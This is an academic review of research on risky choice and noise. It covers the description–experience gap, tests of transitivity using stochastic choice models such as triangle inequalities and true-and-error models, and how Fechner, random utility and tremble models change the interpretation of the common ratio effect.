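### The dispute over described and experienced risks

Regenwetter and Robinson applied their stricter method to the description–experience gap. People often choose differently when they read a gamble's probabilities than when they learn about the gamble by sampling outcomes, for instance by pressing a button that shows one outcome at a time. Early studies suggested that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sample. Some of those studies relied on pooled choices.

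Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, a 2018 comment on this work, stress that the conclusion survived. In the earliest of the three experiments that Regenwetter and Robinson reanalysed, there were six problems in each of the two formats, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of preference. Each hypothesis permits only some of them. The results are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under a hypothesis than under a baseline with no restrictions on the choice probabilities:

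| Hypothesis about rare events | 2004 experiment | 2008 experiment | 2009 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally overweighted in both formats | 0.00000001 | not computed | 0.01 |
| Overweighted in both, but to different degrees | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Overweighted when described, underweighted when sampled | about 300 | at least 100 | at least 10 |

A Bayes factor above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. Since the factors for all three hypotheses are measured against the same baseline, dividing one by another compares the two hypotheses. In the 2004 experiment, the data are about 150,000 times as probable under the third hypothesis as under the second. Even in the 2009 experiment, they are at least 90 times as probable. Analysing the described and sampled problems separately had not led to firm conclusions, so the evidence came from analysing them together.

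Hertwig and Pleskac object, however, that the analysis ignores differences in the outcomes people see when they sample a gamble. If an event has a 10% chance and each person draws ten times, about 35% of people (0.9¹⁰) never see it. Someone else may see it twice and reasonably think its chance is 20%. If that person then acts as though the chance were 15%, they overweight the true probability but underweight what they saw. Regenwetter and Robinson used the true probabilities throughout.

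This choice affects the conclusion. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues accounted for sampling biases in two reanalyses and three new experiments and found the opposite pattern, with people overweighting small probabilities more when they sampled than when they read descriptions. The large Bayes factors are therefore good evidence that choices depend differently on the true probabilities in the two formats, but they do not show that people misjudge the rare events they have seen.

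Hertwig and Pleskac also see reason for caution in the fall of the factors for the third hypothesis from 300 to 100 to 10, since participants in the later experiments took larger samples. This argument is weaker, because the last two figures are only lower limits, so the true values may not fall at all.

Their broader defence is that science needs simplification. Prospect theory grew out of majority choices in a small set of carefully constructed problems, and they point out that it is still the leading descriptive theory of risky choice. A model that tracks every fluctuation in a person's answers may also fit the noise, and so predict that person's next choices worse than a simpler model would. They wish Regenwetter and Robinson had tested their own approach on new choices.

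Regenwetter and Robinson (2019) replied in *The construct-behavior gap revisited* that the comment barely addressed their main point and contained errors and misinterpretations. They had objected to testing a theory with predictions that do not follow from it, and to the belief that repeating a study can correct this. They are right on the main point, because a later and stricter analysis can confirm a conclusion without showing that the original method justified it.

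The disagreement about prediction is harder to settle. Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that describing real differences between people is not overfitting (mistaking noise for structure). They compare people to the faces of a die. The average roll is 3.5, which is not a possible roll, so treating the numbers from 1 to 6 as errors around it misdescribes the die. This rebuts the view that all differences are noise, but a practical worry remains. A researcher who has only a few noisy choices from each person cannot easily tell which face that person is, and may predict their next choice better by relying partly on the group.

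## How can transitivity be tested when choices vary?

Expected utility theory requires transitive preferences, which means that someone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. If the person prefers c to a, the preferences form a cycle and no utility function can describe them, because a would need a higher utility than itself. Prospect theory and most other alternatives to expected utility also assume transitivity. Researchers have therefore looked hard for violations, but they have to infer preferences from choice frequencies, which can form a cycle even when nobody's preferences do.

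The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | a | b | c |
| 1/3 | b | c | a |
| 1/3 | c | a | b |

Suppose a third of people rank three options a, b, c from best to worst, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The majority choices form a cycle, even though every person has a transitive ranking.

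One person can produce the same frequencies over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who teaches in three buildings equally often and always meets her student at the place nearest to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the meeting places are a, b, c from one building, b, c, a from another, and c, a, b from the third. Over a term she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

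### Two conditions on choice probabilities

Let P(a,b) be the probability that a person chooses a over b or, in a group, the average of the members' probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if P(a,b) ≥ ½ and P(b,c) ≥ ½, then P(a,c) ≥ ½.

Weak stochastic transitivity must hold for a person who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair. It fails in Condorcet's example, where P(a,c) is only 1/3. So a violation may just mean that rankings differ between people or change over time.

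The triangle inequality allows for such differences:

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

To derive it, assume that every choice follows some ranking, and let r(abc) be the share of people, or of occasions, with the ranking abc. Adding up the rankings that put one option above another gives

P(a,b) = r(abc) + r(acb) + r(cab)

P(b,c) = r(abc) + r(bac) + r(bca)

P(a,c) = r(abc) + r(acb) + r(bac).

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves r(abc) + r(bca) + r(cab). This is a share of the total, so it cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 when everyone has one of these three rankings, as in Condorcet's example, where 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. But for someone who always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

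The triangle inequality can also fail when weak stochastic transitivity holds. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, give the example of a person who always ranks a above b and b above c but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between a and b, 5% between b and c, and 25% between a and c. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. A violation therefore rules out error-free choice from a mixture of rankings, but not a transitive person who makes errors.

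### Tversky's experiment

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, shown as wheels of chance. In 2007 prices, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, with each gamble offering a 1/24 higher chance of winning and a $1.40 smaller prize than the one before. He suspected that some people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, but take the better chance when the difference is large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next, but the $22.40 gamble to the $28.00 one.

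Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with irrelevant pairs in between. He treated the gamble a person chose more often as the preferred one and found cycles, which he took as evidence of intransitive preferences.

Besides Condorcet's problem, this method works poorly for people who are nearly indifferent. Five gambles form ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices, and only 120 of them are transitive rankings. If someone tosses a coin for every choice and no pair is tied, they have an 88% chance of showing at least one majority cycle.

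Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found only one statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Few researchers seem to have noticed the reanalysis. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. A later Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, although it did not include mixtures of rankings.

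### An order-constrained test

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality instead. With five options there are 20 such inequalities, two for each set of three options. Any choice probabilities that satisfy all 20 could come from a mixture of rankings. With six or more options, satisfying the triangle inequalities no longer guarantees this.

If a person's choice frequencies satisfy every inequality, the mixture model fits perfectly. Otherwise, the violation may still be due to chance. An order-constrained test finds the permitted probabilities under which the data are most likely and measures how much worse they fit than the observed frequencies. These probabilities lie on the boundary of at least one inequality, so the usual chi-squared distribution gives the wrong p-value. For example, one of Tversky's participants violated a single inequality, with a test statistic of 0.71.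 If the true probabilities lie on the boundary, about half of all samples fall on the permitted side and have a statistic of 0. The correct p-value is therefore half of the usual 0.40, or 0.20. With several inequalities, the calculation must account for how their boundaries meet.

Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). The number of violations is a poor guide to their importance, since one participant violated six inequalities, but so slightly that the p-value was 0.34.

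Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. This is the experiment that Birnbaum later searched for signs of drift. Its three sets of gambles were Tversky's at current prices, cash gambles that all had an average payout of $8.80, and gambles for prizes such as paperbacks and film rentals. The results for the 18 students were:

| Gambles | Satisfied every inequality | Violation not significant | Significant violation |
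|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal average payout | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 12 | 6 | 0 |

These counts come from the results for each student and include 36 perfect fits, although the paper's text mentions only 23. Two significant violations in 54 tests are no more than we would expect by chance at the 5% level, but both came from the same student. Two false alarms placed at random among the 54 data sets would belong to the same person less than 4% of the time. Cha and colleagues dropped the first four repetitions of each pair and found that this student still violated the model in both sets of cash gambles. The student's choices probably did not come from a mixture of rankings, though unequal error rates could explain the violations.

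Another student came close to the pattern Tversky had looked for. The student chose the $25.20 gamble over the $23.80 one 80% of the time, $26.60 over $25.20 85% of the time, and $28.00 over $26.60 90% of the time, but chose $28.00 over $23.80 only 20% of the time. The violation was not significant in the full data, but it was when Cha and colleagues dropped the first four repetitions. They ran many tests, so this result may be due to chance.

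To check that their test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that broke the inequalities. The test rejected the model for 77% of them. This figure does not measure how well the test detects small violations, because probabilities chosen at random often break the inequalities by a wide margin.

### Different ways of being transitive

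A person can be transitive by keeping one ranking and making mistakes, or by choosing without error according to a ranking that changes. In *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) compared models of both kinds and intransitive models on data from seven earlier experiments and a new one with time pressure. Most people were transitive, but different models fitted different people. A person's type was largely stable from one setting to another.

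Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, give results for each person in one experiment. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues had asked 30 people to choose between five gambles, with 20 repetitions of each pair, while they lay in a brain scanner. Using an index of cyclical choices, they had classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues compared four models for each person with a baseline that placed no restrictions on the choice probabilities:

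| Best description | Participants |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 8 |
| Mixture of transitive rankings | 6 |
| Mixture of rules that ignore small differences | 4 |
| Baseline with no restrictions | 3 |
| Not enough evidence | 9 |

A transitive model therefore best described at least 14 people, but no single transitive model would have suited them all. One participant's data were about 350 times as probable under weak stochastic transitivity as under a mixture of rankings, while another's were about eight times as probable under the mixture.

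Some of the seven people whom Brown and colleagues assigned to the other two descriptions may have been transitive. Rules that ignore small differences can produce transitive rankings, and a mixture of rankings also described one of the four people assigned to such rules well. Brown and colleagues also used a low threshold for assigning someone to a model, a Bayes factor of about 3.2.

### Cycles that the triangle inequality misses

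Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that intransitive choices can satisfy the triangle inequality. Someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a has a sum of 2, while someone with the opposite cycle has a sum of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A person who follows the first cycle two thirds of the time and the opposite cycle one third of the time has an average of 1, which satisfies the inequality. This person's choice probabilities are the same as those in Condorcet's example, although the person is never transitive. Following the first cycle half the time and the ranking acb the other half also satisfies the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues had acknowledged that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data.

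Birnbaum distinguishes these cases by looking at which answers occur together. In his true-and-error model, a person's true preferences are fixed within a block of trials that contains every pair at least once. They may be transitive or intransitive and may differ between people and between blocks. For each pair, the person has a probability e of choosing against the true preference, and the errors are independent of one another.

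Researchers can estimate the error rate, e, from repeated choices within a block. As in the earlier formula for switching, two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In an experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 71 of 327 people, or 22%, gave different answers to one repeated pair, so e was about 0.12.

The model gives the expected frequency of each observed pattern of answers by adding up the probabilities that each true pattern would produce it, weighted by how common each true pattern is. Suppose the error rates for the pairs ab, bc and ac are e₁, e₂ and e₃. A person whose true ranking is abc will show the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃. A person who truly has that cycle will show it with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃).

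Birnbaum illustrates the difference with invented data from 200 blocks:

| Observed pattern | Blocks | Expected if all answers are independent | Expected under the true-and-error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 25 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| acb | 39 | 26.8 | 39.8 |
| bac | 6 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| bca | 18 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| cab | 24 | 38.1 | 23.8 |
| cba | 6 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 71 | 55.0 | 70.7 |
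| b over a, c over b, a over c | 11 | 7.0 | 10.3 |

The frequencies are 79.5% for a over b, 60% for b over c and 40.5% for a over c. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.99, which is between 0 and 1, so the triangle inequality holds. But the response patterns fit a person whose true preferences follow the first cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a) in 66% of blocks and the ranking acb in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. Birnbaum could not find a mixture of transitive patterns that fitted acceptably.

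His other objection is that the order-constrained test assumes independent answers. In the experiment with 327 people, independent answers would have produced about 146 changed answers on the pair described above, twice the actual number. Differences between people can produce such a gap on their own, as with the switching rates in the Berlin experiment, so the gap does not show that one person's answers depend on each other. The evidence on whether they do is the disputed evidence for drift described earlier.

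Cha and colleagues reply that the triangle inequality does not require independence. If a person's ranking changes during the experiment, the average over all trials is still a mixture of rankings, so only the p-values could be wrong. They also point out that many published versions of the true-and-error model give each person a single true pattern throughout the experiment. These versions also treat a person's answers as independent, and they cannot detect the mixtures Birnbaum worries about. This criticism does not apply to the version in which true preferences change between blocks.

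Five gambles allow 1,024 patterns of answers, and 20 repetitions are far too few to estimate how common each one is. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, some pairs also appeared a second time before others had appeared once, so the trials did not form proper blocks. Birnbaum is right that choice frequencies alone cannot exclude mixtures of cycles. To look for these mixtures, however, researchers need data collected in blocks, preferably with fewer options.

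The two sides disagree less about how common intransitive preferences are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of their participants were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles. Among the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% had the same transitive ranking and 9% had the reverse. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, are more favourable to Tversky. They reviewed six replications of his task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. A model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fitted most participants very well. Such violations could also come from changing rankings, but their predictable direction makes them less likely to be just random errors.

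### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually answer more slowly, and make more errors, when they are close to indifferent, so the option that consistently leads among a person's faster choices can reveal which one they prefer. The method allows for errors and changing tastes, as long as people respond faster when their preference at that moment is stronger and the noise in that preference averages to zero.

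They applied it to Kalenscher's data and to an experiment in which 60 people each made 960 choices. For each person, they examined the sets of options that could form a cycle and kept those for which response times revealed every preference:

| | 60-person experiment | Kalenscher's 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Average share of these that were intransitive | 19% | 14% |
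| Lowest and highest share for one person | 2% and 40% | 0% and 50% |

People often accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance several times in a row, and then gave up a much better chance for a much bigger prize. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such choices.

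That conclusion would follow if they knew each person's true choice probabilities and response times, but they estimated these from a limited number of answers. One of their examples, participant 27 in Kalenscher's experiment, chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of repetitions, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. The participant completed the cycle by choosing the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60% of repetitions. But 60% is only 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would pick the $450 gamble at least 12 times with a probability of about a quarter. If both papers number participants the same way, Brown and colleagues classified this person as having a mixture of transitive rankings.

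Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that transitive preferences should produce no revealed cycles. With 20 repetitions, however, people whose preferences are transitive but who are nearly indifferent will sometimes show a cycle by chance. The evidence against transitivity would be stronger if there were clearly more cycles than in simulations of such people.

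## What frequencies does expected utility predict once choices are noisy?

Expected utility theory predicts that a person who strictly prefers one lottery to another will choose it every time, but people often don't. *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2014) reproduces an example from a 1951 experiment, in which a participant could accept or refuse a bet with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize. He faced each version of the bet 14 times. He never accepted it when the prize was 7 cents and always did when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize rose.

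Expected utility alone doesn't predict a particular choice frequency for those intermediate prizes. To get a prediction, researchers have to add a model of noise, and their experiment then tests the theory and the noise model together. The same frequencies can contradict expected utility under one noise model and agree with it under another.

### Four models of noise

The common ratio problem makes the models easy to compare. Option A pays x for sure, B pays a larger prize y with probability p, and C and D are A and B with their winning probabilities multiplied by r. With u(0) again set to 0, the expected utility of A is u(x) and that of B is p·u(y).

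In the constant-error model, a person has a fixed preference but picks the wrong option with a constant probability e, perhaps because their attention lapses. Economists call this mistake a tremble.

In a Fechner model, errors are more likely when the options are close in value, as if the person misjudged each lottery's expected utility by a random amount. The probability of choosing A is F(u(x) − p·u(y)), where the function F rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the two expected utilities are the same. The usual choice for F is the logit rule,

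F(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)),

where d is the utility difference and λ is the person's precision. Someone with a high λ rarely errs, and someone with a λ of 0 might as well toss a coin.

Under random expected utility, a person's tastes vary from one choice to the next, but the person makes no errors. Each choice starts with a random draw of a utility function, and the person takes the lottery with the higher expected utility under that function.

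The random parameter model is a special case in which the utility functions belong to one family and differ only in a parameter, usually the coefficient of relative risk aversion, ω. The person chooses A whenever they draw an ω above ω*, the value at which A and B are equally good. With Kahneman and Tversky's prizes and a power utility function, ω* solves 3,000^(1−ω) = 0.8 × 4,000^(1−ω), so ω* is 0.224. Someone whose ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.9 therefore chooses the sure 3,000 with probability (0.9 − 0.224)/0.9, or 75%.

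The four models give these choice probabilities:

| Model | Probability of choosing A over B | Probability of choosing C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 1 − e if u(x) > p·u(y), e if u(x) < p·u(y) | The same |
| Fechner | F(u(x) − p·u(y)) | F(r·[u(x) − p·u(y)]) |
| Random expected utility | Chance of drawing a function with u(x) > p·u(y) | The same |
| Random parameters | Chance of drawing an ω above ω* | The same |

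### What happens when the probabilities shrink

The Fechner model differs from the others because scaling down the winning probabilities also scales down the utility difference:

r·u(x) − rp·u(y) = r·[u(x) − p·u(y)].

Suppose u(3,000) is 9.5, u(4,000) is 10 and λ is 1. The sure 3,000 has an advantage of 9.5 − 0.8 × 10 = 1.5 over an 80% chance of 4,000, and the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. When r is 0.25, the advantage falls to 2.375 − 2 = 0.375, and the probability of choosing the safer option falls to 59%. The person prefers the safer option in both pairs, as expected utility requires, but errs more often in the second.

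If the two answers are independent, such a person chooses A and D with probability 0.82 × 0.41, or about 34%, and B and C with probability 0.18 × 0.59, or about 11%. A researcher who expected noise to produce both violations equally often would interpret this difference as a systematic common ratio effect. Loomes (2005) therefore warned in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that the interpretation of a gap between the two frequencies depends on the model of noise.

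The Fechner explanation has two testable implications. First, one person's probability of choosing the safer option can't fall from above 50% to below it, however small r is. Second, someone who prefers the riskier option should show the opposite effect. If A has a disadvantage of 1.5, the person chooses A 18% of the time and C 41% of the time. Loomes and Pogrebna note that researchers have seldom reported such reversed effects, though they may have picked prizes likely to produce the usual effect.

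Under random expected utility, r has no effect however the utility functions vary, because every function that favours A also favours C. Constant errors also leave the probability unchanged, unless people make more errors in one pair than in the other. If the error rate is 10% in the first pair and 30% in the second, the share choosing the safer option falls from 90% to 70%.

A fall from 82% to 59% is therefore evidence against random expected utility but not against a Fechner version of expected utility. The dispute over the common ratio effect depends largely on which version researchers start from.

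### Independence as a rule about frequencies

Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, turned the independence axiom into a condition on choice probabilities, which they call linearity. Let P(L, M) be the probability of choosing lottery L over lottery M. For any third lottery N and any λ above 0 and below 1 (here a mixing proportion, not precision), linearity requires that

P(L, M) = P(λL + (1 − λ)N, λM + (1 − λ)N).

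Random expected utility satisfies this condition because every utility function that can be drawn obeys independence, so the mixing does not change the probability of drawing one that favours L. The common ratio problem is the case where N pays nothing and the mixing proportion is r.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that random expected utility is equivalent to four conditions, one of which is linearity. The others are that choice probabilities do not jump as the mixing proportions change gradually, that adding a lottery to the menu never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, and that people never choose a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. The last condition is doubtful because it rules out choosing a coin flip between two available lotteries, and some of Agranov and Ortoleva's students paid for such a coin flip.

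Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that a noise model that violates linearity already assumes that expected utility is false. In a Fechner model with independent noise, the noisy values that determine a choice almost never have the expected-utility form. In their example, a person chooses between $10 for sure and a 90% chance of $30, where u(10) is 8 and u(30) is 12. The expected utilities are 8 and 10.8, and the person misjudges each by up to 1 in either direction. These errors can change the difference of 2.8 by at most 2, so the person never chooses the $10. But when both winning probabilities are divided by four, the difference falls to 0.7, and the person chooses the chance of $10 about 21% of the time.

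This looks odd if the noise represents changing tastes, because tastes that always satisfy expected utility could not produce it, however they changed. It is less odd if the noise represents careless evaluation, because a wrong choice in the second pair loses only a quarter as much utility. Linearity is therefore better supported as a definition of expected utility with varying tastes than as a description of how people make mistakes.

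### Which models survive pooling

If mixing in a third lottery leaves every member's choice probability unchanged, it also leaves the group's expected frequency unchanged, because that frequency is the average of those probabilities. A group of error-free expected-utility maximisers therefore satisfies linearity whatever their tastes, and so does a group whose members' tastes also vary from one choice to the next. From the frequencies alone, researchers can't tell either group from a single person with random expected utility.

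The constant-error model predicts that one person will choose A and C equally often, and a group should too if each member has the same error rate in both pairs. But the group's choice frequencies won't look like those of one person with a constant error. If 60% of people prefer A and everyone errs 10% of the time, the group chooses A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, whereas any one member would choose it either 90% or 10% of the time.

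Pooling people who each follow the logit rule generally produces frequencies that don't follow it. Suppose one person chooses a over b and b over c 90% of the time, while another tosses a coin for every choice. Under the logit rule, the odds for a over c are the odds for a over b multiplied by the odds for b over c. For the first person, these are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 99%. The two people's average frequencies are:

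| Choice | First person | Second person | Average | Logit chooser with the same first two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| b over c | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| a over c | 99% | 50% | 74% | 84% |

Ballester and Apesteguia, in *Stochastic Representative Agent*, proved the general result that a group of people who each follow the Luce model (also called the logit rule) need not follow it collectively, but a group of people who each fit the broader random utility model also fits it collectively. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response*, found something similar for players in games who choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. One can construct a single representative player for a mixed population, but except in rare cases that player's noise can't be independent and identically distributed across actions, even if every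 real player's noise is.

Pooling also removes the 50% limit on the Fechner explanation of the common ratio effect. Suppose the logit rule applies with a λ of 1, A has an advantage of 3 for 60% of people, and B has an advantage of 12 for the other 40%. When r is 0.25, these advantages fall to 0.75 and 3:

| | Share of group | Chooses A | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious people | 60% | 95% | 68% |
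| Bold people | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Whole group | 100% | 57% | 43% |

The majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, although nobody's preferences violate expected utility. This happens because the cautious people err much more often when the advantage of their preferred option shrinks, while the bold people prefer theirs so strongly that they still rarely err.

Such mixtures can't explain every reversal. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% of people chose A and 35% chose C. If 80% of a mixture of logit choosers choose A and r is 0.25, at least about 56% must choose C. The share is lowest when 88% of people each choose A with a probability of 0.91 and the rest always choose B.

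### The case against each model

Fechner models predict too many dominated choices. In the earlier example, where u(4,000) is 10 and λ is 1, the expected utility of a 21% chance of 4,000 is only 0.1 higher than that of a 20% chance of the same prize, so the logit rule implies that the person chooses the 20% chance almost 48% of the time. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes cite evidence that people choose plainly dominated options much less often than such models predict.

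Fechner models can also misorder people by risk aversion. Multiplying someone's utility function by 10 changes none of their preferences, but it multiplies every utility difference by 10 and so changes the probabilities. To compare two people, researchers have to put their utility functions on a common scale, and expected utility theory doesn't supply one. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate the problem with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. With the standard power utility function, m^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), a person prefers the gamble if ω is below about 0.185. Their logit formula gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column is for a random parameter model with a logistic distribution and a precision of 2.5:

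| Risk aversion, ω | Chooses the gamble, Fechner model | Chooses the gamble, random parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | Almost never |

When ω is above 0.75, the Fechner model implies that more cautious people take the gamble more often. As ω rises, the utility function becomes so flat over these prizes that the utility difference approaches zero and the probability of taking the gamble approaches one half. The same frequency can therefore correspond to two different levels of risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that, with the usual utility functions and independent noise, this happens for every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one and bold people prefer the other. In a random parameter model, a higher ω always lowers the probability of choosing the riskier gamble.

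The problem affects estimates of how much people differ. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to the choices of 253 Danish adults:

| Estimated risk aversion | Fechner model | Random parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Most cautious fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Most cautious fifth, with the precision estimated for everyone | 0.71 | 1.92 |

If researchers assume that everyone is equally precise, as in the last row, the most cautious fifth look hardly more risk-averse than the whole sample in the Fechner model. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated each person's risk aversion from the same experiment and found the same compression of differences, which mostly disappeared when they let precision vary between people. These comparisons show that an assumption about noise can hide real differences in taste, but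 not that the random parameter estimates are correct.

Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, had already found signs of the scale problem in an experiment where 53 people each made 500 choices. In his Fechner estimates, a person whose ω was higher by 1 typically had a λ about 70 times as high, as one would expect if higher precision were needed to offset flatter utility functions. His solution, contextual utility, divides the utility difference between two lotteries by the utility difference between the best and worst prizes in the pair. With three possible prizes, greater risk aversion then makes people more likely to choose the safer of two lotteries with the same average payout. In data from Orme and Hey's experiment, contextual utility predicted choices better than either the standard Fechner model or random preferences.

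Contextual utility doesn't remove the scaling effect, because both common ratio pairs have y as the best prize and 0 as the worst. Apesteguia and Ballester also object that contextual utility can still misorder people when there are more than three possible prizes.

Keffert and Schweizer think that these critics sometimes ask too much. Suppose two lotteries have the same worst prize and differ only in that one has some extra risk among its best prizes. A moderately cautious person dislikes the extra risk, but an extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst prize and is nearly indifferent, so their choices can reasonably be closer to a coin toss. This defence doesn't help with the choice between $5 and the gamble, because the worst prizes there are $5 and $1, and an extremely cautious person should care a lot about that difference. Keffert and Schweizer share the critics' concerns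 about models that add noise directly to expected utility, but they defend some models that measure the strength of a preference in money instead.

Random expected utility has the opposite problem with dominance. Every increasing utility function ranks a dominating lottery higher, so the model predicts a probability of 0 for choosing the dominated one. But people do choose dominated options, especially when the dominance is hard to see, as in the budget experiment by Dembo and colleagues.

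Apesteguia and Ballester dealt with this by adding a tremble to the random parameter model, and estimated its probability, e, at about 5% for the Danish sample. If P is the probability of choosing the safer option without trembles, trembles change this probability to e + (1 − 2e)P. The result is the same in both common ratio pairs, so the model still predicts equal frequencies. But a constant tremble also implies that people choose an obviously worse option as often as one that takes effort to recognize as worse, which is hard to believe.

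The constant-error model allows dominated choices, but on its own it can't explain why the participant in the 1951 experiment accepted the bet more and more often as the prize rose. For a person with one fixed preference, the frequency of acceptance should jump from e to 1 − e at a single prize.

### Noise that looks like a preference

If a person's tastes vary and they also make Fechner errors, they can choose one option more often even though they usually prefer the other. Bhatia and Loomes give the example of a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's utility for an amount of money is that amount to the power α, so they prefer the sure $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when it is above 1. If α is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4, the person prefers the sure $5 on 60% of occasions. But Bhatia and Loomes calculate that, with logit errors,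 the person chooses the gamble 53% of the time.

This happens because utility differences are larger when α is high. When α is 0.4, the sure $5 has an advantage of 0.65, and the person still takes the gamble 34% of the time by mistake. When α is 1.4, the gamble has an advantage of 3.04, and the person takes it 95% of the time. Errors therefore reverse the cautious preferences much more often than the bold ones. Neither kind of noise is biased towards the gamble by itself, but a researcher who looked only at the more frequent choice would call this person risk-seeking.

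Noise in how people weight probabilities can produce choices that look like the common ratio effect in the same way. Bhatia and Loomes consider someone who values money in proportion to its amount and whose probability weights vary around the correct ones, so that they sometimes underweight an 80% chance and sometimes overweight it. With logit errors added, this person more often than not chooses $8 for sure over an 80% chance of $10, and a 20% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $8.

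With the assumed noise levels, the formulas give about 52% for the sure $8 in one choice and just over 50% for the 20% chance of $10 in the other. This is a reversal, but it is far smaller than Kahneman and Tversky's 80% and 65%. The person also maximises expected utility only at the centre of the distribution, and distorts the probabilities on almost every occasion. The example is good evidence that researchers can't infer a preference from a slim majority, but weaker evidence that noise accounts for the large reversals in famous experiments.

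The same problem can lead researchers to misjudge differences between people. Suppose a man chooses the even chance of $10 over the sure $5 in 53% of cases and a woman does so in 47%. If his α varies as in the first example and hers is fixed, the average α is about 0.9 for him and 0.95 for her, so his underlying tastes are more cautious than hers even though he takes the gamble more often.

Bhatia and Loomes also simulated choices by people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model that allowed only for logit errors. The model made very cautious people look less cautious than they were, and made risk-neutral people look cautious. For people who treated probabilities correctly on average, the estimated weights were distorted as in prospect theory. A model with both kinds of noise gave estimates close to the true values, though Bhatia and Loomes knew what form the noise took in these simulations.

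## Does the common ratio effect survive when noise and differences between people are allowed for?

Researchers have tested the common ratio effect with many prizes and probabilities besides Kahneman and Tversky's. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected data from 39 articles that tested 143 versions of the problem. The data cover 14,909 pairs of choices and show how many people chose AC, BD, AD and BC in each version. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment is missing because its raw data are lost.

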